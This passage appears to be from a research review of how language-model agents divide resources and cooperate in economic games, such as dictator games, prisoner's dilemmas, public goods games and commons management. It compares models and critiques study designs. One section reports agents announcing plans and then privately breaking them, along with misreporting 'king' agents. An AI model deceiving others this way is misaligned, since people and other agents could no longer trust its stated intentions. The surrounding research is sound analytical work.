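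Giving an agent a principle also didn't make it the best at following that principle. The Rawlsian agent was supposed to protect the worst-off patient, but the prioritarian agent did this better. The prioritarian agent also beat the utilitarian one on expected survival, the measure Chaki and colleagues chose for utilitarianism. All these measures are crude because they count any positive amount of a resource as meeting the need for it. A patient who needs 20 hours of nursing and gets one hour counts the same as one who gets all 20.

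Agents that negotiate for themselves don't reliably reach good agreements. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), language models acted as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. They easily reached agreements, but only 21% of a Claude model's deals and 14.5% of GPT-5.4's came close to the largest possible joint gain. Only about 8% of each model's deals were both efficient and reasonably even.

### Why do agents split money evenly but not goods?

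Under neutral instructions, most of the models in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator game gave half. Models don't favour equality as much when they divide goods among several people. This might be because an equal division may lower the total, and because the model doesn't always have a stake in the result.

| Task | Does equality lower the total? | Does the model have a stake? | What models mostly do |
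|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, neutral instructions | No | Yes | Give half |
| Charness and Rabin's choices | Often | Yes | Choose the larger total |
| Planning for others | Usually | No | Choose efficient or envy-free allocations |
| Welfare leaderboard | Usually | No | Favour some recipients |
| Pirates' swaps | Sometimes | Yes | Accept gains and refuse losses |

Models often choose an unequal division when an equal one would reduce the group's total, even when they act as planners with nothing to gain. Selfishness therefore can't be the main reason, and the effect on the total explains more of the pattern.

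Having a stake in the division has no consistent effect. When Hosseini and Khanna assigned GPT-4o the role of person B in a nearly identical version of the problem above, it most often gave itself only 20, although as an outsider it had most often given B 60. In another problem, it most often gave one person 43 as an outsider but took 52 when it played that person. The pirates' refusal to give anything up is also hard to reconcile with the generosity of many dictators. The roles may explain some of this difference, because a dictator is responsible for the whole division, while a pirate only has to say whether it would like to trade.

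Models sometimes fail to divide things equally even when doing so wouldn't lower the total payoff. One of Hosseini and Khanna's problems included three goods and 5 units of money. If each person gets the right good, their payoffs before the money is divided are 45, 40 and 45. The total is the same whoever gets the money, and giving it all to the second person makes everyone equal. People did this 55% of the time, GPT-4o 8%, Gemini 2%, and Claude and Llama never.

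A simpler habit of dividing whatever is easy to count into equal parts could explain both results. In another problem, the people valued the goods identically, and all the models except GPT-4o split the money equally even though this left the payoffs unequal. More recent models sometimes do something similar in negotiations. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents needed different amounts of a shared resource for their projects, but they asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds. In nearly half of those rounds, another division would have been better for the pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this most often, followed by Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini.

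The ordinary dictator game can't distinguish a habit of halving the money from a preference for equal payoffs, because halving the money also makes the payoffs equal. Researchers could separate the two by giving the recipient $4 before the dictator divides $10. A dictator who wants equal payoffs would then give $3, while one who halves the money would give $5.

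## How do agents treat one another when no added rule rewards cooperation?

In a social dilemma, every player affects the outcome, whereas a dictator or a planner decides it alone. Each player can gain by leaving the others to show restraint. Researchers need to know how agents behave in these dilemmas without an institution before they can tell what an institution adds.

### Cooperation rates by developer and generation

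Affonso's comparison of 25 models is the widest baseline. The models played 38 games in 51,906 trials, and ten of the games count towards a model's cooperation rate. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. In the other three, players share a resource that collapses if they take too much, split a restaurant bill equally whatever each one ordered, or decide whether to visit a bar that is only pleasant when it's quiet. The bar game isn't really a social dilemma, since neither choice is cooperative.

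Cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

| Developer and model line | Cooperation rate, older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
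| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Haiku | Claude 4.5 39.8% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

Affonso concludes that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's models and rose across Google's. The small models fit this pattern, although OpenAI's steepest decline, from 50.3% to 1.5%, compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano one. The larger models don't fit it, since GPT-5.4 cooperated twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

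All 38 games were repeated, most for ten rounds and the rest for 5, 15 or 20, and the models knew the number in advance. Even without an added rule, a partner could punish a defection in the next round, so the averages reflect both goodwill and fear of retaliation.

In round ten, the final round, agents can defect without fear of later retaliation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 57% and 59% of the time in that round, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 54% in round nine to zero, and GPT-4.1 dropped from 47% to 1.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 32%, although its average cooperation rate is close to Sonnet 4.6's.

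The averages also depend on the partners. Sixteen mostly small models played each other and a set of fixed programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies its partner's last move. The nine other models, including all the Sonnet and Opus ones, played only the programs. Claude Haiku 4.5's partners had cooperated in half of the preceding rounds, while Opus 4.6's had cooperated in 72%. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had reacted to each partner's last move as before, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%. That would close almost half of the gap between the two models, although Opus may have prompted some of its partners' cooperation by cooperating itself.

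### Why do other experiments find near-total defection?

In Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval benchmark, recent models mostly defect when no added rule rewards cooperation. This doesn't conflict with Affonso's result, because the CoopEval agents played a single round and were told to maximise their own points, while Affonso's agents played several rounds with no stated goal.

But agents given such instructions sometimes still cooperate. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents with the goal of maximising their own payoff chose between an action that helped the group and one that paid them more. Anthropic's Fable chose the helpful action in 97.9% of decisions and Opus in 46.3%, even though both understood the payoffs perfectly.

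Some models also treat a repeated game as if it had only one round. *SODE* (2026) found this in the written reasoning of reasoning models, which often calculated the payoffs for the current turn and defected when cooperation would have served them better. The same models ended up close to mutual cooperation with generous partners and close to mutual defection with extortionate ones. An experiment that used only unfriendly partners would therefore make these models look as if they defect regardless of partner.

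*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded very strongly to their partner's strategy. All three always cooperated in a "harmony game", where cooperating is also each player's best choice, so they didn't avoid cooperation in general.

Payoffs can't explain every failure to cooperate, though. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could share information without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Mini still treated information as something to trade, and o3 called one piece of it "a great bargaining chip".

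How often a model cooperates can depend as much on the details of the game as on the model. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 20% of the time in Affonso's games but almost always in the prisoner's dilemma of *The Memory Curse* (2026), regardless of how many past rounds it could see. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 87% of the time with no history, 99% with one round and 25% with 80 rounds. In both cases, the models chose without reasoning first.

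Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked models for whole strategies instead of single moves. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash) each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. A simulation started with equal numbers of each type and let the higher-earning ones spread until only one type was left. The cooperative type won more often than either of the others in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. It did best with GPT-5.4 Mini, winning 70% of the runs under one prompt.

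That need not contradict OpenAI's decline, because Zúñiga Bolívar told the models which attitude each strategy should have. A win shows which type earned more, not which type the model prefers. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies were unusually weak, and under the plainest prompt they earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. Its neutral strategies, which come closest to a free choice, cooperated with each other 88% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the other three models.

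### Do agents hold back when restraint would benefit everyone?

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents bid for a shared resource, such as capacity on a network. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share of the resource in proportion to it. If every agent halves its bid, all of them get the same share as before for half the price, but each is then tempted to bid a little more than the others. These are the payoffs when two agents both value the whole resource at 2:

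| A bids | B bids | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 1.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.21 | 0.34 | 1.55 |

In the first row, neither agent can gain by changing only its own bid. The last row shows roughly the most profitable reply to a bid of 0.10.

When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, the agents settled on selfish bids like those in the first row. In another version, they told agents to maximise profit over ten rounds and explained that everyone gains if all bids fall together. They also advised them to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative partner and punish an exploitative one. These agents moved towards the largest total without communicating, but because they had been given a plan, the result doesn't show that they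 would have found it themselves. Agents with a long-term goal but no such advice changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

Yao and colleagues argue that fairness is central to the agents' restraint. In one example, an agent had bid 0.1 and its partner 0.2, as in the second row. The agent kept its bid at 0.1 and wrote that it was inviting the partner to match it and "equalize our profits". But it also noted that it was already earning more than at the start, so the bid was consistent with both fairness and self-interest.

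The researchers found similar behaviour in a Cournot game, a standard model of competition in which each agent chooses a quantity and everyone's profit per unit falls as the total quantity rises. Two equal agents who act selfishly choose 5 units each and earn 25 each. If they both choose 3.75 instead, they each earn about 28. The agents started at 5, one cut its quantity, the other followed, and both reached 3.75 in the fifth round. When the researchers made one agent's partner raise its quantity, the agent retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the partner cut back. In the last round, the agent chose the most profitable quantity for itself, much as Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of Affonso's games.

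With more than two agents, cooperation developed only if they could see each other's individual choices. An agent can calculate its own profit from the total quantity, so Yao and colleagues infer that the agents also care about fairness. A simpler explanation is that agents shown only the total couldn't work out a cooperative quantity, because they weren't told how many others were playing.

Cooperation also broke down when agents valued the resource very differently. When the difference was small, they acted alike, but past a threshold that Yao and colleagues don't report, they suddenly switched to selfish play. The researchers suggest that an agent matches its partner until doing so means giving up too much.

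Self-interest alone could produce such a switch. If one agent in the bidding game values the resource more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival does, it earns more when both bid selfishly than it would from an even split, even a free one. Both agents would still gain by keeping their unequal shares and lowering their bids in proportion. An agent that thinks of cooperation as matching its partner will miss this option.

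### When are equal payoffs a good sign?

Two agents who both bid 0.5 earn equal payoffs, as do two who both bid 0.1, but the second pair earns almost twice as much. The prisoner's dilemma used by Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *More at Stake*, has the same feature. Its payoffs are penalties, so lower numbers are better:

| Choices | Penalties | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 and 2 | 4 |
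| One defects | 0 and 10 | 10 |
| Both defect | 6 and 6 | 12 |

A researcher who measured only equity would rate mutual defection as highly as mutual cooperation. If one of two defectors starts to cooperate, the total payoff rises but equity falls sharply, so the researcher might also mistake a first step towards cooperation for a failure.

Huynh and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by the same number, which changes the stakes but not which choice is better. The first version of their study, from January 2026, used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. As the multiplier rose from 0.1 to 10, the share of agents that seemed to defect unconditionally fell by about half.

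A later version with five models, including Gemini 3.5, found less agreement. The multiplier changed cooperation by as much as 64 percentage points, but in opposite directions for different models. Most of the change came at multipliers of 1 or less, where the prompt contains numbers such as 0.2. There, some models cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one. A cooperation rate measured at a single scale therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of units.

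The agents' choices also depended more on their own previous moves than on their partners'. A pair could therefore stay in mutual defection partly because both agents tended to repeat their last move.

### What happens when one agent has more power?

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared pool of $120 for 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30, in steps of $3. Whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Taking $3 therefore earns an agent a net 25 cents and costs each of the others 75 cents. Together, the agents would earn the largest possible total, $1,440, by taking nothing.

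In three other versions, one agent has more power:

- A boss has the same $30 limit as the three workers but moves last, after seeing what they took.
- A king also moves last and can take everything that is left.
- A misreporting king also announces the size of the pool to the others beforehand, and can lie about it.

The prompts explained the roles and payoffs without encouraging either greed or cooperation. The table shows the average total payoff for six of the 11 models and how many of five runs the pool survived for all 12 rounds.

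| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1,052 (5) | $1,083 (5) | $953 (5) | $640 (3) |
| GPT-5 | $925 (5) | $942 (5) | $185 (0) | $178 (0) |
| o3 | $929 (5) | $704 (2) | $551 (2) | $587 (1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $920 (5) | $512 (2) | $62 (0) | $60 (0) |
| GPT-4o mini | $1,032 (5) | $195 (0) | $42 (0) | $46 (0) |
| o4-mini | $611 (2) | $312 (0) | $54 (0) | $49 (0) |

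Across all 11 models, the survival rate fell by 35% with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a misreporting king. The king's effect is partly due to the rules, which let one agent empty the pool. The boss's effect is more surprising, because a boss can't take more than a worker. That drop must come from the order of moves or from the role names in the prompt.

The models failed even though they understood the game. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions, but its pools collapsed in the first round when there was a king. o4-mini correctly judged every announcement about the size of the pool, yet its pools lasted only 1.2 rounds on average with a misreporting king.

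Equality fell much less than total payoff. A standard measure of equality dropped by 4% with a boss, 15% with a king and 29% with a misreporting king, while total payoff dropped by 32%, 68% and 73% for the six models in the table. Under the rules, payoffs can be exactly equal even when the pool collapses. If all three peasants take $30 in the first round, the king is left with $30 too. This empties the pool, and each agent earns $10.

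Borah also reports an efficiency score, which compares how much the agents took with the most they could sustainably take. In the game with equal agents, GPT-5 gets a perfect score and GPT-4o gets 0.81, even though GPT-4o's agents took less and earned more. GPT-4o's agents earned 73% of the largest possible payoff, while GPT-5's earned 64%.

### Do agents favour their own group?

Agents with equal power can still treat each other unequally. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) sorted agents, usually eight at a time, into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another, and kept a log of what it had given and received. Chen then gave the agents single decisions and measured favouritism as the points an agent gave the candidate from its own group minus the points it gave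 the other candidate. The experiment covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

Earlier experiments had found that a group name alone causes strong favouritism, but the agents in them couldn't keep any points. When Chen ran the task that way, the name added about 6 points of favouritism in the typical model that responded to it. This fell to about 2 when agents could keep points, and shared history then mattered more. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the name added 2.3 points and ten rounds of history added 7.8 more. The effect extended to strangers with the same group name. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism and nearly always split the points evenly.

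Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones to find out what the agents were learning from history. In the last column of the table, each group favours its own members, but the candidate from the agent's own group has been stingy towards the agent, while the candidate from the other group has been generous.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
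|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Most of the models copied whatever their group had done, including favouring the other side. GPT-6 Astra's fairness in the real games was therefore partly self-fulfilling. It opened with an even split, saw the other copies do the same, and kept splitting evenly. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, since it copied generosity towards outsiders but mostly did not copy favouritism towards insiders. When a candidate's own record conflicted with group membership, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models followed the record and the four smallest followed the group.

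The size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording. A plain-prose version of the prompt reduced the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to about zero, but the nine strongest OpenAI models showed a clear effect under all four wordings.

Favouritism doesn't necessarily widen the gap between groups. In another version, Chen gave three groups different amounts of wealth and showed everyone's wealth in the prompt. Agents in the poor group favoured their own members more than agents in the rich group did. With 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, the poor group gained more than the rich one over ten rounds. When Chen left the wealth figures out of the prompt, this redistribution disappeared.

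## Do repeated play, rewards and punishments raise cooperation?

Repeated play gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Rewards and punishments let players respond more directly, by spending their own money to raise or lower someone else's payoff. All three rely on direct reciprocity, so they work only if agents notice how others treat them and change their behaviour accordingly.

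### When does repetition make cooperation worthwhile?

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two cooperators earn 2 each per round and two defectors earn 1 each. A lone defector earns 3 and leaves the partner with 0. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ (delta) that the same players meet again. Suppose also that the partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. The player can expect these totals:

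- by always cooperating: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − δ)
- by always defecting: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. Defecting gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, so a player who expects at least one more round on average gains nothing overall by defecting. This condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who always defect also have no reason to change, however long they expect to play.

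Under permanent retaliation, one mistake ends cooperation for good. *Tit-for-tat* is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. With these payoffs, it deters defection at the same threshold. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 3 and then 0, instead of 2 and 2. After that, the partner cooperates again. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting and average 1.5 each per round until one of them does not retaliate.

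A known final round undermines these incentives to cooperate. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a selfish player defects in it. If both players foresee this, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) therefore told its agent only that there was a good chance of another round, although every game lasted thirty rounds.

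Researchers who overlook this difference can misread their results. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treated cooperation rates of 89 to 95% as a departure from selfish play in a game of known length. But the agents did not know the length, so selfish players could have cooperated too. The second version corrected the error.

Agents don't consistently respond to the chance of another round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) raised the probability that the game would end after each round from 10% to 25% and then to 75%. With the payoffs above, selfish players could sustain cooperation in the first two cases but not the third. As the probability rose, the Gemini model became less forgiving and the OpenAI model more forgiving, until at 75% Gemini always defected and the OpenAI model always cooperated. Tewolde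 and colleagues found that changing this probability didn't affect how well repetition worked.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared a public goods game of exactly ten rounds with one that had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more out of 20 in the open-ended game, although that game would last only five rounds on average. Telling the model it was in the final round changed its contribution at only one temperature tested. Teo concludes that the model responds to the type of game without working through the rounds. Some larger models seem to track when a game will end, since Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's games.

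### Do agents adapt to their partners?

*SODE* tested five small open models from 2024 and 2025 against four programs for 30 rounds. Two "generous" programs always cooperated after the agent had cooperated, while two "extortionate" programs defected first and cooperated only some of the time after the agent had. The prompt included the number of rounds and an instruction to maximise total score. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a lone defector earned 5 and its partner 0.

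The main measure was how much more often an agent cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. The difference was 53 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 33 for a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. It was close to zero for a third reasoning model, Olmo 3 7B, and for Gemma 3 12B. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 12 points more often with the extortionate programs. *SODE* calls this lack of adaptation "passive compliance" and treats it as a weakness that others can exploit.

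But the programs' published rules imply that compliance pays. These are the long-run points per round for the agent and the program:

| Program | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.9 and 3.7 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Mild extortion | 2.5 and 3.3 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Mild generosity | 3.0 and 3.0 | 1.6 and 0.9 |
| Strong generosity | 3.0 and 3.0 | 2.2 and 0.7 |

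An agent that always cooperates earns more against every program than one that always defects, yet *SODE* would record it as failing to adapt. Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner resembles rejecting a low ultimatum offer, since the agent gives up points to close the gap between its score and its partner's. Refusing could earn the agent more points later if the partner learned from it, but these programs never change their rules.

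A reminder that the best move in one round may not give the best total raised Qwen's difference to 80 points. Qwen kept cooperating with the generous programs, which improves its total, but its cooperation with the extortionate ones still collapsed, which brings no such gain. The reminder had no clear benefit for Llama, which still cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

Larger, newer models also respond to some parts of a game and ignore others. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, an agent could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below a target of 120, everyone risked losing all the units they had kept. An agent keeps 20 units if everyone contributes an equal share of the target, and an average of 40 × (1 − risk) if nobody contributes, so reaching the target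 leaves the group better off only if the risk is above 50%.

In the basic prompt, the researchers wrote that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split, but they didn't state a goal for the player. In another version, they used neutral wording and told agents that only their own payoff mattered. The table shows how much the agents contributed when the risk was zero and any contribution was wasted. The last column covers all risk levels under the basic prompt.

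| Model | Contribution at zero risk, basic prompt | Contribution at zero risk, own payoff stated as goal | Groups reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

All the models except Grok contributed roughly an equal share at every risk level above zero. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly when asked separately whether paying or keeping the money had the higher average payoff, but their contributions barely changed. Stating the goal stopped most of the wasted contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed clearly less at low risk than at high risk (7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%). Extreme caution might explain paying at low risk, but it can't explain paying at zero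 risk.

The models responded to other players, but often poorly. With scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, and the level of risk explained very little. Qwen and Grok each put in about 30 of their 40 units even when their partners never contributed and no agent could reach the target alone. Qwen also tended to contribute nothing in the final round, even when the group still needed its share. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

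### Does repetition make agents keep their word?

If agents can announce their plans, repeated play gives them a reason to be honest, because others can stop believing an agent that lies. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Five agents played each of six games for ten rounds and were told to maximise their own outcome. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose privately. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted the others.

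How often a model acted against its own announcement depended heavily on the game. In groups of copies, Claude never did this in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort, but did it 62% of the time when one player had to volunteer to bear a cost. The deviation usually appeared first in the model's private plan, and did so more than 90% of the time in the settings where broken announcements were most common. This is weaker evidence of scheming than it may seem, because the prompt required the model to state its planned action and planned announcement separately, which suggests that the two might differ.

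Agents that break their announcements sometimes help the group. In one game, diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal that the others help pay for. Everyone earns 3 if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke their announcements in more than 96% of decisions. GPT-5.2's agents promised cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. Llama's agents did the opposite and earned almost 3 each.

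Agents often became more honest when games were repeated. In the public goods game, GPT and Claude acted against nearly all their announcements in the first round, but against only about 10% or fewer by the end. Greater honesty didn't always lead to cooperation. When GPT and Claude agents shared a restaurant bill, most of them promised cheap meals in the first round and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they openly announced expensive meals. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned only 2 each.

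Llama did badly in the restaurant game when its partners were other models. A single Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, who earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who earned 2.62 each. It tended to order cheaply when the others promised to do so. Repeating the game for ten rounds didn't protect it from partners who broke their promises.

### Do agents reward and punish one another?

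Sanctions can target one free rider without ending cooperation with everyone else. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round had three steps:

1. Each agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't.
2. Each agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.
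3. Each agent received 20 more tokens. Members of the sanctioning group saw one another's contributions and could spend these tokens on sanctions. A reward token cost 1 and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment token cost 1 and took away 3.

The prompts didn't state a goal. Agents could punish a low contribution immediately, but they got new identification numbers every round, so they couldn't take revenge on a particular agent later.

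If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, each token contributed returns 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23, to its contributor. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing them therefore gains 20 × (1 − 0.23), or about 15.4. Each punishment token removes 3, so five remove 15, slightly less than the gain, and six remove 18. One token from each of the other six agents is therefore enough to make free-riding unprofitable.

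Rewards could provide the same incentive, but each contributor would need about 16 reward tokens in every round. A threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone contributes. But each token spent on punishment lowers the group's total by 4, while a reward only moves money from one agent to another.

The study copies the design of an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues (2006) ran with people, and the table compares the models with those people. The human figure for joining the sanctioning group comes from the final rounds.

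| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Joined sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | no data |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
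| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse. Even so, punishment seems to have lowered payoffs considerably. Without it, the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 for each token contributed. GPT-4o earned almost exactly that, but Llama earned 4.4 less, which corresponds to about one punishment token per agent per round. As a result, Llama earned less than GPT-4o despite contributing much more. The o3-mini agents with high reasoning earned less than the 40 they would have had by contributing nothing and neither rewarding nor punishing one another.

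The reasoning models in the lower half of the table contributed 9.5 tokens on average, compared with 15.4 for the other four. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and its contributions fell towards zero over time. Its reasoning was often that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. At low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly contributed a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also found more free-riding among reasoning models.

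These results don't show that reasoning itself makes agents selfish. All the reasoning models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* came from OpenAI, and the newest dates from January 2025. o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, although the researchers ran the high-reasoning setting only once.

Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain Llama's high contributions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues weakened punishment so that each punishment token removed only 1 token from its target. Cancelling the gain from free-riding would then have taken 16 punishment tokens. Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens and o1-mini 6.1, though each result comes from a single run. The agents could always choose a group with sanctions, so we can't tell from this experiment what they would have contributed if sanctions hadn't existed.

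### Does punishment raise contributions?

Teo made that comparison in groups of four Qwen 2.5 agents, with and without punishment. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member. A punishment point again cost the punisher 1 token and removed 3 from the target, so four points would cancel the 12 tokens an agent gained by contributing nothing. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

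| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised the final contribution from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the agents, it slightly lowered contributions at every model size. Three of the models punished generous contributors more than stingy ones, which could discourage generosity. But the 32B model mostly punished low contributors, and its contributions didn't rise either.

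Some people punish generous contributors in revenge for being punished themselves. Teo found almost no sign of this among agents. The amount of punishment an agent received was nearly unrelated to the amount it gave in the next round, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12.

Teo's prompts may explain this. The published prompt for the punishment decision lists only the current round's contributions, so an agent doesn't know about earlier punishment and can't take revenge for it. The published prompts for the contribution decision don't mention punishment. They show past contributions and the agent's own earnings, which at most hint that someone has punished it. If these prompts are complete, as Teo's appendix indicates, punishment could hardly have worked as a threat.

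The effect was also smaller than that of a change in wording. The 7B model's final contribution was 12.6 when the prompt used the word "punishment" and 16.0 when it called the same sanction a "fee", compared with 15.6 in the game without sanctions.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Llama contributed more than three times as much as o1-mini under the same rules, so the choice of model clearly affects contributions. But all of Teo's agents came from one model family, Qwen 2.5, so the experiment can't show whether punishment would also fail with other models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used almost the same rules with twelve open models. Of the eleven compared with people, eight contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none matched people's contributions at the end. Other models therefore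 also have trouble reproducing the human pattern, though this result doesn't isolate the effect of punishment.

The information given to agents may also explain the difference. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the prompts explained the sanctions before agents contributed and listed the punishments and rewards they had received. Running the same models with both sets of prompts would show how much the information matters.

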